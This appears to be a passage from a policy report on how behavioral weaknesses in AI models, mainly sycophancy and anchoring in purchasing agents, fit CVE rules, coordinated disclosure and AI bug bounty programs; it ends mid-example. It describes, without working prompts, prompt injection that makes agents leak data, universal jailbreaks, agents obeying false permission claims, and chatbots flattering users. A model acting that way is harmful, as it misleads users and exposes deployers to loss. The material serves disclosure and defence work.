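| A chatbot flatters its own user | Almost nothing they can use | Rephrase questions, switch models, adjust the product | Publish promptly |
| A purchasing agent follows a high opening price | Little, since sellers already open high | Value the item first, require approval | Publish promptly |
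| An agent accepts false claims of permission | Little, since the trick is easy to try | Check permissions separately | Publish promptly |
| An unusual phrase makes an agent overpay, and a fix is coming | A great deal | Limit spending until the fix arrives | Keep the phrase secret until a set date |
| An unusual phrase makes an agent overpay, and no fix is likely | A great deal | Limit spending permanently | Publish the danger and the limits, withhold the phrase |

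The same tendency can move from one row to another, as flattery does when a deployer lets the chatbot grant refunds. Publishing promptly still makes sense in that case, because the trick is easy to guess and the deployer needs to know about it before connecting the model to its accounts.

The last row is the hardest case because there is no clear point at which to end the secrecy, and someone will probably find the phrase eventually. The developer can publish most of what protects people without revealing the phrase, since a deployer doesn't need it to set a spending limit. But a deployer does need it to test whether its own safeguard works. The developer would have to run that test for its deployers or share the phrase privately with a few of them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

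## Giving private notice first through coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure developed for software bugs, with shared identifiers and customary deadlines. It relies on agreement that the problem is a vulnerability and on a patch to wait for, but behavioral weaknesses often lack these.

### From report to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's software lets any customer read other customers' orders. The researcher sends the software's maker a private report with steps to reproduce the problem. The maker acknowledges the report, repeats the steps on its own copy and confirms the fault. The two sides agree on an embargo, and the maker's engineers start fixing it.

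Meanwhile, a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization authorized by the CVE Program, assigns the flaw an identifier. Many of these authorities are software makers that number flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose remit best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a root decides whether the flaw qualifies. If it does, the root has another authority assign the identifier, so a company can't keep a public flaw off the list just by ignoring it.

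An analyst also rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which helps customers decide what to repair first. When the fix is ready, the maker publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and explains how to update. The numbering authority must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the authority must reject the identifier, so the list can't serve as a register of secret weaknesses.

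The CVE Program does not require private notice or set the length of an embargo. Each participant follows its own disclosure policy.

Some flaws affect many vendors at once, for example because their products use the same component. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles such cases. It contacts the affected vendors and works with them toward a common publication date, so that one vendor's advisory doesn't expose another vendor's customers. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to have heard of coordinators like this.

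### Whether sycophancy or anchoring could get a CVE

The current rules, in force since August 25, 2026, still define a vulnerability by whether someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. That sounds broad enough to cover a model's behavior, but the rules advise against counting anything as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.

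Applied to the weaknesses discussed so far, the rules would probably give these results.

| Weakness | Security impact | Could it receive a CVE? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot agrees with its own user's mistake | None, since nobody gains access to anything | Almost certainly not |
| A purchasing agent follows a high opening price | The owner loses money, but no data or access | Probably not |
| An agent opens private files for a stranger who falsely claims permission | The stranger gains access | Plausibly, for the product |
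| An agent obeys hidden instructions to send out private data | Confidentiality is lost | Yes, for the product |

The anchoring case is the least certain. If a company's security policy says its agent must never pay above a set limit, and a seller uses an extreme opening price to push the agent past it, a numbering authority could call the product vulnerable. But the fault would be that the company left the limit to the model's judgment when ordinary software could have enforced it.

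Numbering authorities may not base a decision solely on a product's use of AI. This prevents them from rejecting every AI report, but reports must still meet the test of security impact. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook in which the program's AI working group concentrates on prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group emphasized that most issues arise in applications, not in the models.

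The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further and argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks but not models. It treats bias, memorized training data and susceptibility to manipulated inputs as statistical behaviors that application designers must deal with. NVIDIA supplies AI software and models, so it has a stake in what CVEs cover, but its reading fits the definition's emphasis on security.

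The rules leave some room for behavioral weaknesses. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should accept that. If a case remains unclear after a good-faith effort, an authority should lean toward assigning a number, so that people have a name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Social and technical changes can also make something a vulnerability that was not one before. A flaw can receive a number before any fix exists, so the lack of a patch would not exclude sycophancy.

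The early machine-learning entries show what kinds of flaws have received CVEs in practice. CVE-2023-29374, in the LangChain toolkit for building products on language models, was an ordinary security flaw that let an attacker run code through a model. CVE-2019-20634 is closer to a weakness of the model itself. An attacker could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email filter gave to many messages and use them to train a copy of the filter to practice on. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy was to reveal less information rather than build a better model.

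In a third case, the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE. It would be hard to get one under today's rules, which generally exclude ways around "inherently imperfect" detection unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective. A jailbreak that sometimes gets past a safety filter could fail to qualify for the same reason.

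If several products built on one model share a weakness, the number of CVE IDs assigned depends on whether the model can be used safely. If it can, each product that uses it unsafely should get its own ID; otherwise, one ID covers them all. An agent that accepts false claims of permission can be used safely with a separate permission check, so each product that lacks one would get its own ID. This suits deployers, who can add the check, but it gives the public no common name for the model's tendency.

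### Judging a model by its own promises

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for problems that the CVE list leaves out. They would judge each model against its own model card instead of applying one definition to every product. The card would state the model's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and its scope (the boundaries of its use and its known limitations).

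In one of their sample statements, a vendor promises that its malware detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten for any customer with over 100 devices. If such a customer finds that it misses two in ten, they can report a flaw. A chatbot's developer could likewise promise in the model's card that, when users object without giving evidence, the model will keep a correct answer at least 95% of the time. A finder who measured 80% on a fair sample could then report sycophancy without arguing about whether it counts as a security problem.

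The finder would submit sample inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they violate the model card. The vendor would check whether the samples support the claim, then accept or reject the report. It could reject a report whose samples were biased, for instance because the finder had kept only the failures. The finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data. That access matters when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may otherwise be the only one able to verify the problem.

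The difficulty is that the vendor writes the model card, and it can list a problem as a known limitation or promise very little. If the card promises nothing about sycophancy, for example, the vendor has little to answer for when someone reports it. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with a sparse one for Mistral's model, which other developers were meant to adapt.

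A "common use" clause would close part of this gap. Once enough people used a model for some purpose, problems with that use would become reportable even if the vendor had never listed the use. Personal advice is probably a common enough use of popular chatbots to meet any reasonable threshold. The panel could also decide that a problem outside the scope was harmful enough to publish.

After accepting a report, the system would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions of the model. This matters more for sycophancy than for most software bugs, because any new round of training can bring it back. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, with model cards, statistical reports, vendor responses and an independent panel. A trial with a willing vendor can show whether the procedure works, but not whether a company would accept a ruling that hurt its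 sales.

### Sending one report to many recipients

A finder who has measured a weakness well may still not know where to report it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Finders would send the center a standard report that includes how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. The center would forward the report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and help handle requests for more time.

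This would take two decisions away from a lone researcher, who is poorly placed to know which products contain a model or how long a developer needs. It would also give one organization a large store of reports of unfixed weaknesses. Because of that risk, Longpre and colleagues designed their tool, FLARE-AI, not to keep the reports people write with it by default.

They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including those of AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine provided for public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's bug bounty, to 53 for MITRE's AI security project. Only two had a field for whether the finder had already published or was about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first. Most collected the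 model's name but not its exact version or how the finder had accessed the model, both of which affect measured sycophancy.

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the rest of the form, which has six required fields. Someone reporting a chatbot that flatters its users might answer no to the question about bad intent and would then skip the questions about attackers, while someone reporting an agent that overpays after a high opening price would answer yes.

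The finder can download the finished report or have the tool send it to selected recipients in a format their software can read. Once the finder names the affected model, the tool suggests the relevant developers, coordinators and databases. Without such a tool, the finder has to find and contact each recipient alone. In a version of its policy posted on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, for example, Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to write to each company separately.

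Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations and had security researchers try prototypes of the reporting form on real flaws the researchers had found earlier. They improved the form as a result, but they have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a report to many organizations also makes an embargo harder to keep. If each of ten recipients had an independent 3% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. For a weakness that is hard to guess, it would be safer to send the full report to the few organizations that can repair the model and a shorter notice, without the method, to the other recipients.

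### Transluce's two sets of rules

Transluce's policy, adopted in August 2026, combines the customs of software security with much looser rules for behavioral weaknesses. Transluce wants to warn developers early where that is likely to reduce harm, but also to stay free to publish research that holds them accountable. These aims can conflict, because a longer embargo gives the developer more time but puts less pressure on it.

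For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days after telling the developer. The two can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same vulnerability.

For behavioral flaws, the policy doesn't set a deadline, guarantee the developer any notice, or commit Transluce to publishing. Instead, Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during a reasonable notice period, and whether silence in the meantime would help or harm the public. On the last point, it asks whether publication would help consumers choose safer products without giving malicious actors meaningful help.

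Ordinary sycophancy is a poor candidate for secrecy on all these counts. No one has a complete fix, so a short wait is unlikely to produce one, and keeping the problem secret prevents people from choosing a less flattering model. A sudden increase after an update is different, because the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A few days' private notice might then lead to a faster fix, but users would still have reason to want an immediate warning.

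The classification works less well for dangerous weaknesses that nobody can repair. Suppose an odd phrase reliably makes purchasing agents overpay. If the developer can block the phrase, the weakness meets Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability and the 60-day limit applies. If no feasible fix exists, the weakness counts as a behavioral flaw, although it is at least as dangerous. Transluce can still withhold the phrase under an exception for information that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit. That result is sensible, but it depends on Transluce's judgment instead of a rule whose outcome a developer or user could predict. Universal jailbreaks are similarly difficult to classify because Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities even though they may have no specific technical fix.

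Transluce may also give no advance notice to a company that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that offers them no safe harbor, meaning a promise not to take action against good-faith testing. When it does give notice, it may withhold some of the prompts that trigger a weakness. It can then use those prompts to check whether the developer fixed the broader tendency or only trained the model to handle the reported examples.

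The exception for binding agreements may matter most. A developer can require Transluce to sign a confidentiality agreement in exchange for privileged access, and Transluce then promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator with privileged access could therefore be less free to publish than someone using the public website.

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. Two evaluators could meet such a requirement with very different deadlines, but a developer or reader could look up each evaluator's terms in advance.

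### How long the clocks run

Software researchers have often set a limit of 90 days between privately reporting a flaw and publishing it. Cattell and colleagues describe an early use of this limit for a language model. In 2023, Google researchers privately told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, then waited 90 days before publishing.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) announced much shorter time limits for bugs the company finds in other parties' software. The new terms apply to bugs reported from January 1, 2027, and are set out in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

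| Policy | What it covers | Usual limit before publication | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic until the end of 2026 | Bugs it finds in others' software | 90 days | In-progress reports keep their old deadlines |
| Anthropic from 2027, critical and high severity | The same | 30 days, or when a patch comes out if sooner | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Anthropic from 2027, other bugs | The same | 45 days, or when a patch comes out if sooner | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
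| Anthropic, bugs under active attack | The same | 7 days | 7 days |
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Publicly available AI systems | 60 days | By mutual agreement |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws | AI systems, with sycophancy named as an example | None | Not applicable |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity bug on February 1, 2027. If no patch appears, it aims to publish on March 3, or on March 17 with an extension. The old limit would have expired on May 2. If the maintainer releases a patch on February 11, Anthropic can announce the bug that day, but would generally withhold the full technical details until March 13 to give people time to install the patch.

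**None of these Anthropic deadlines covers Claude's own behavior.** If Anthropic learned that Claude had become more sycophantic, this policy would not require it to tell anyone. Reports that outsiders make to Anthropic fall under a separate policy, and one version of Anthropic's bounty terms asked finders to keep their findings confidential until the company confirmed in writing that they could publish. OpenAI draws a similar boundary in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which introduces a policy for vulnerabilities in third-party software.

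Anthropic gave two reasons for the cut: AI models now help write fixes, and different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a bug no longer stays secret for months. The rediscovery argument applies at least as well to a chatbot's behavior, since many people try different wordings on it every day. The argument about faster fixes is weaker for chatbots. AI may speed up parts of retraining, but a developer still has to check that the new version has no new faults.

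Shorter deadlines have a drawback even for software. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so the share may rise, but finding bugs has outpaced fixing them. Anthropic also admitted that it had left some serious vulnerabilities unpublished past its 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

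At a July 2026 forum, the CVE Program (2026) heard that duplicates, false positives and low-quality AI-written reports were worsening the backlog. Adding every measured tendency of every chatbot to the same queue would probably delay repairs to more urgent software bugs. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give leading AI companies a role in numbering the vulnerabilities they discover, but it is meant for software bugs found with AI, not for cataloging how the companies' own models behave.

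### What an embargo is for when no patch exists

The CVE rules describe an embargo as time for the supplier to develop a fix or mitigation. A mitigation reduces the harm without removing the cause, and developers and deployers can often provide one for a model they can't yet repair. How long an embargo is useful therefore depends on what they intend to do with the time.

| Use of the time | Reasonable end of the embargo |
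|---|---|
| Checking the finding | The developer has reproduced it or answered with its own data |
| Adding a filter, changing the model's instructions or restoring an old version | The change is live and the finder has tested it |
| Helping deployers add spending limits or human approval | They have had a fixed period to do so |
| Retraining the model | The new version is out, or an agreed date has passed |

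Developers should get some time to check a finding before it is published, even when attackers would gain nothing from it. The tester may have used an outdated version of the model or a prompt that the model recognized from a famous experiment, and a false warning could drive people away from a good product. For sycophancy, a week or two should usually be enough to check, and there is little reason to wait longer. A developer may also want time to prepare its public response, but that alone doesn't protect users.

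Waiting for retraining is harder to justify, because the work can take months and may fail. Anthropic says in its software policy that it will agree on a timetable with the vendor when a flaw in critical infrastructure or a technical specification can't be fixed within 30 or 45 days. A finder could make the same arrangement with a model's developer. The agreement should set a final date and require the protective steps to be published in the meantime.

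Anthropic's seven-day limit for software bugs that attackers are already exploiting is a useful precedent for ending an embargo early. But it only works if defenders can recognize an attack, and a seller who uses anchoring against an agent can look like any other seller. Deployers could watch for indirect signs, such as their agents paying more for the same goods.

### Weaknesses that several developers share

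If one model has a weakness, a model from another company may have it too. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and warn that publishing them before everyone has acted carries extra risk. One developer might fix its model in a week and want to announce it while a rival's customers are still exposed. But waiting for the slowest developer lets a company that does nothing control when the public finds out. A coordinator can set one disclosure date for all the developers and grant extensions only to those making progress.

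However, a finder shouldn't assume that a weakness in one model exists in others, since Jhang's results show how much anchoring varies between models. The test itself is therefore the most useful thing to share, so that each developer can measure its own model. Sharing it privately also keeps new test questions off the public web, where they could end up in training data and spoil later measurements.

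In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic made an early call for a process through which developers could tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, signed an agreement to share such information. The agreement covers threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws in the models themselves. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes these flaws as ones that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality".

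Read literally, "intended functionality" could include sycophancy and anchoring, since nobody intends an assistant to abandon correct answers or overpay. But the examples cover only jailbreaks, manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and other ways around safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's February *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It emphasizes biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. There is no public sign that members have used the agreement to warn one another about flattery or bargaining weaknesses.

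The narrow emphasis is understandable, because rivals have more reason to cooperate against a shared catastrophe than to discuss how much their assistants flatter users. The Forum also has to comply with competition law and protect members' trade secrets. It exchanges information confidentially, so outsiders can't check what a member knew or when.

Confidential exchange can still speed up fixes, and the Frontier Model Forum plans to try it with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing and suggests that developers could voluntarily brief government agencies on early findings. Neither channel reaches the shop or clinic that has built a product on a member's model. The problem is greater with open models, because anyone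 may have downloaded a copy and no developer or coordinator has a complete list of the people to warn.

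## Inviting and paying for outside reports

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody finding a weakness and deciding to report it. Developers encourage this through vulnerability disclosure programs, which tell outsiders where to send reports and often promise them safe harbor, and through bug bounties, which also pay them. Both are common in the software industry. But most current programs would reject a report that a chatbot flatters its users, and few would accept one that an agent overpays when a seller opens with a high price.

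### The terms of a program

A developer has to choose a scope, meaning the products and problems it will consider. A report outside the scope usually earns nothing, and the program's legal protection may not cover the tester. If the scope is vague, testers waste time on problems the developer never meant to accept.

The developer also decides how much proof to require. One working demonstration is usually enough for a software bug. A report about behavior needs many runs, but requiring hundreds will put off people who don't know whether they will be paid.

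Rewards influence what testers look for, and OpenAI's rewards give someone who can find both software bugs and harmful AI behavior a strong reason to look for software bugs. The company's security bounty pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its separate bounty for harmful AI behavior opened with a top reward of $7,500 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

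Safe harbor matters most to people who test safeguards, because they often have to make requests that the developer's usage rules forbid. Sycophancy tests are less likely to break those rules, since they can be as simple as asking for the capital of Australia and then doubting the answer.

The last choice is whether the reporter may publish. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* set a default for companies that use its bounty platform and allow disclosure there. A resolved report's contents become public within 30 days if neither side objects, although a company's own policy can add conditions. This default would rarely help someone who reported sycophancy, because a developer can seldom mark it as resolved.

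### What 264 AI companies accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a paid bounty program, 16% had an unpaid disclosure program, and 8% offered only an email address or similar channel.

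Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning such vulnerabilities and only 8% having no channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The acceptance rates for particular problems are based on far fewer policies, because each rate covers only the policies that named the problem as either in or out of scope.

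| Problem | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but its conclusion gives 14%, which matches one in seven. The 27% for jailbreaks is three policies out of eleven, and three is only about 1% of the 264 companies. If one more of the eleven had accepted jailbreaks, the rate would have risen by nine points. These percentages therefore show which problems companies tend to exclude, but they can't support a precise estimate for the industry.

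The study has no separate category for sycophancy or anchoring. The closest categories are hallucinations and harmful output, which one company defines to include "misleading responses". When companies explained an exclusion, they most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases) or called the behavior expected (seven). Others cited unreliable reproduction (five), low risk (four) or the lack of a direct fix (two). A company could reject a report of sycophancy for any of these reasons.

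Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, general failures and limitations of AI systems for 25%, and misinformation for 15%. The policies, however, concentrated on technical attacks. Newsworthy harms are probably overrepresented among the incidents, because the database relies on press reports and public submissions, while companies often handle technical attacks quietly. Even so, the comparison suggests that many people who see an AI system cause harm would find no program that covers their report.

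A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor, for example, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. So the 18% understates how many companies would act on a report, but it shows how few tell testers in advance that they would.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% also offered some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. This may only mean that companies with detailed policies are more likely to include both. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

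### The largest developers' programs

Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and some large developers have since opened new programs. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text takes over a user's agent and, for instance, makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the report indicates "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope.

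A tester needs more runs than the rule might suggest to prove a 50% success rate. If an attack works in 12 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 points, so the true rate could easily be below half. At the same observed rate, the tester would need about 93 attempts to bring the lower end of the interval above 50%. The threshold also excludes some serious attacks, such as one that works 10% of the time and would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that encounter it.

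Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the scope includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000. Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although a prompt injection that altered a victim's data would presumably still qualify.

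Anthropic has concentrated on jailbreaks that could help someone cause a catastrophe. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against a system Anthropic had not yet released. More recently, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking assistance from Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has run similar private campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer all ten of the program's forbidden questions on biology and chemistry.

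Microsoft uses a separate severity table for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other company, mainly to refine rewards and the criteria for them. They quote Microsoft's description of one type of flaw, in which an input leads to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output".

### Where a report of sycophancy or anchoring would end up

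None of these scopes mentions either weakness by name, so the following placements are readings of the published terms.

| Program | A chatbot agrees with its user's mistake | An agent overpays after a high opening price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Probably rejected, unless there is a specific fix | Possibly accepted, if the loss is material |
| Google, AI program | Redirected to the feedback button | Probably redirected to the feedback button |
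| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Microsoft, as Piao and colleagues describe it | A poor fit | A poor fit |

OpenAI's terms are the most open to reports of behavioral weaknesses. The company will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have discrete remedies. A chatbot that abandons a correct medicine dose when a user doubts it creates a fairly direct path to harm, but ordinary sycophancy has no discrete remedy. A tester would have a much better case if they measured sycophancy before and after an update and reported a sudden increase within days of it, because OpenAI could restore the previous version.

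An agent that overpays fits OpenAI's category of other harmful actions better than its category of hijacked agents, because a seller who asks a high price influences the agent without taking control of it. The tester would have to show a material loss, and OpenAI might not count an extra $10 spent on a printer as one. A report that the agent exceeded a limit set by its owner would be stronger, because the tester could state a failure rate.

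Google would have to decide whether the purchase counts as a change to the victim's account. A purchase the agent made without permission might qualify, but an approved purchase at a poor price probably would not, since the owner had asked for it and only the agent's judgment was bad. Microsoft's description fits anchoring poorly because an anchored estimate varies from run to run and often looks reasonable.

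Piao and colleagues also quote an Anthropic policy that encourages reports on "model safety concerns". Someone who found Claude unusually sycophantic could try that channel, but couldn't tell from such a general invitation whether the company would treat sycophancy as a safety concern or pay for the work.

A tester could also miss out on a reward by reporting a familiar problem. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new program, excluded issues the company already knew about. Every large developer knows that language models can be sycophantic, so a useful report would have to add something, such as a subject on which the model gives in to users far more often than usual.

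### Google's reason for excluding content problems

In the October announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report unsafe content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. They wrote that the buttons capture details that Google's safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context. They described the remedy as long-term safety training across the whole model. By this reasoning, bounties are unsuited to unsafe content, because they typically reward reports of faults that an engineer can identify and repair.

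Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that fixes don't always take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. When they tried Google's feedback options, they received no acknowledgment and couldn't track their reports. The forms let them flag a particular answer but not describe the method used to get it.

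Their point about quick fixes is stronger for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon no matter how the user got the model to produce them, but it can't block agreement, because agreement is often correct. Google's description of the remedy as long-term training therefore seems fair for sycophancy.

A report is still useful when the remedy is slow, because developers need to know where a model is weakest before they can train it to do better, and a deployer can add a safeguard in the meantime. The feedback button is also poorly suited to reporting sycophancy, because it records one answer at a time and sycophancy is a pattern across many conversations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same problem about jailbreaks. A user who sees a single agreeable reply may not know anything is wrong, and a researcher who has measured 1,000 replies has no suitable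 place to submit the result.

A developer could reserve its bounty for faults with specific fixes and offer a separate, unpaid form for measured findings about behavior. Piao and colleagues found eight companies that excluded AI issues from their formal programs but gave people another way to report them, such as a safety team's email address. Such an address is easy to set up, but it is useful only if someone reads and answers the messages.

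### Confidentiality, grading and silence

The bounty rules of SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, tell people to send model issues to a safety email address. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with screenshots showing that the model had given dangerous weapons advice, and received only an automated reply.

This is one researcher's account of one report, and the company's staff may have fixed the problem without writing back. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the problem was fixed or ignored, and so can't judge whether publication would be safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to stay silent, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this was the reason here.

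Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the terms of the private bounties for biological, chemical and similar dangers. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant could warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

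These programs have good reason to require confidentiality, because a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and want the agreements to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. But they also want researchers to be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. The case for lasting secrecy would be much weaker in a bounty for sycophancy, because attackers would gain little from the findings, and a developer that copied its weapons terms into such a program would mainly be protecting its reputation.

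Severity grading is another source of dispute. Developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and appeals to an independent expert. Both have an interest in the outcome because they do the kind of research that these programs govern, but anyone can check most of their complaints about the programs' terms against the companies' own documents.

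OpenAI has argued that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", in a passage that Piao and colleagues quote. Anthropic writes in a policy on HackerOne that it fully supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. That seems more permissive than the private bounty's terms, so a researcher would need to check which document governs a given report.

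Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program meets several of the objections. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. They attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which reportedly caused access to Fable 5 to be suspended over a jailbreak days after the model's release. The program shows that a developer can accept reports on a dangerous subject without requiring reporters to keep them secret permanently.

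Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading these reports. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

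Anthropic does the grading, but a researcher can use the scale to predict a grade and dispute it. The scale wouldn't work for sycophancy, which would score 0 because it doesn't help a hacker. A comparable scale for behavioral weaknesses would have to start from the harm to users: how often the model fails, how serious the consequences are, and whether the user is likely to notice.

### A bounty for departures from a model's documentation

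Cattell and colleagues' planned trial of judging a model by its own model card took place at DEF CON in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the perspective of the people who judged the reports. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with WildGuard, a second model that screened for harmful requests and answers. To earn a reward, they had to show that the system departed from its documentation in a way that mattered. The organizers had deliberately made claims that the model could not meet, so there were many discrepancies to find.

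Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges returned most of the reports after a quick first check. The most common fault was showing only one example of an already known kind of failure.

The winner of the prize for best single submission gives an example of such a promise in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The card stated that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose that the true rate is exactly 95% and a tester asks 20 questions about one group. The chance of seeing 18 refusals or fewer, which looks like a violation, is about 26%:

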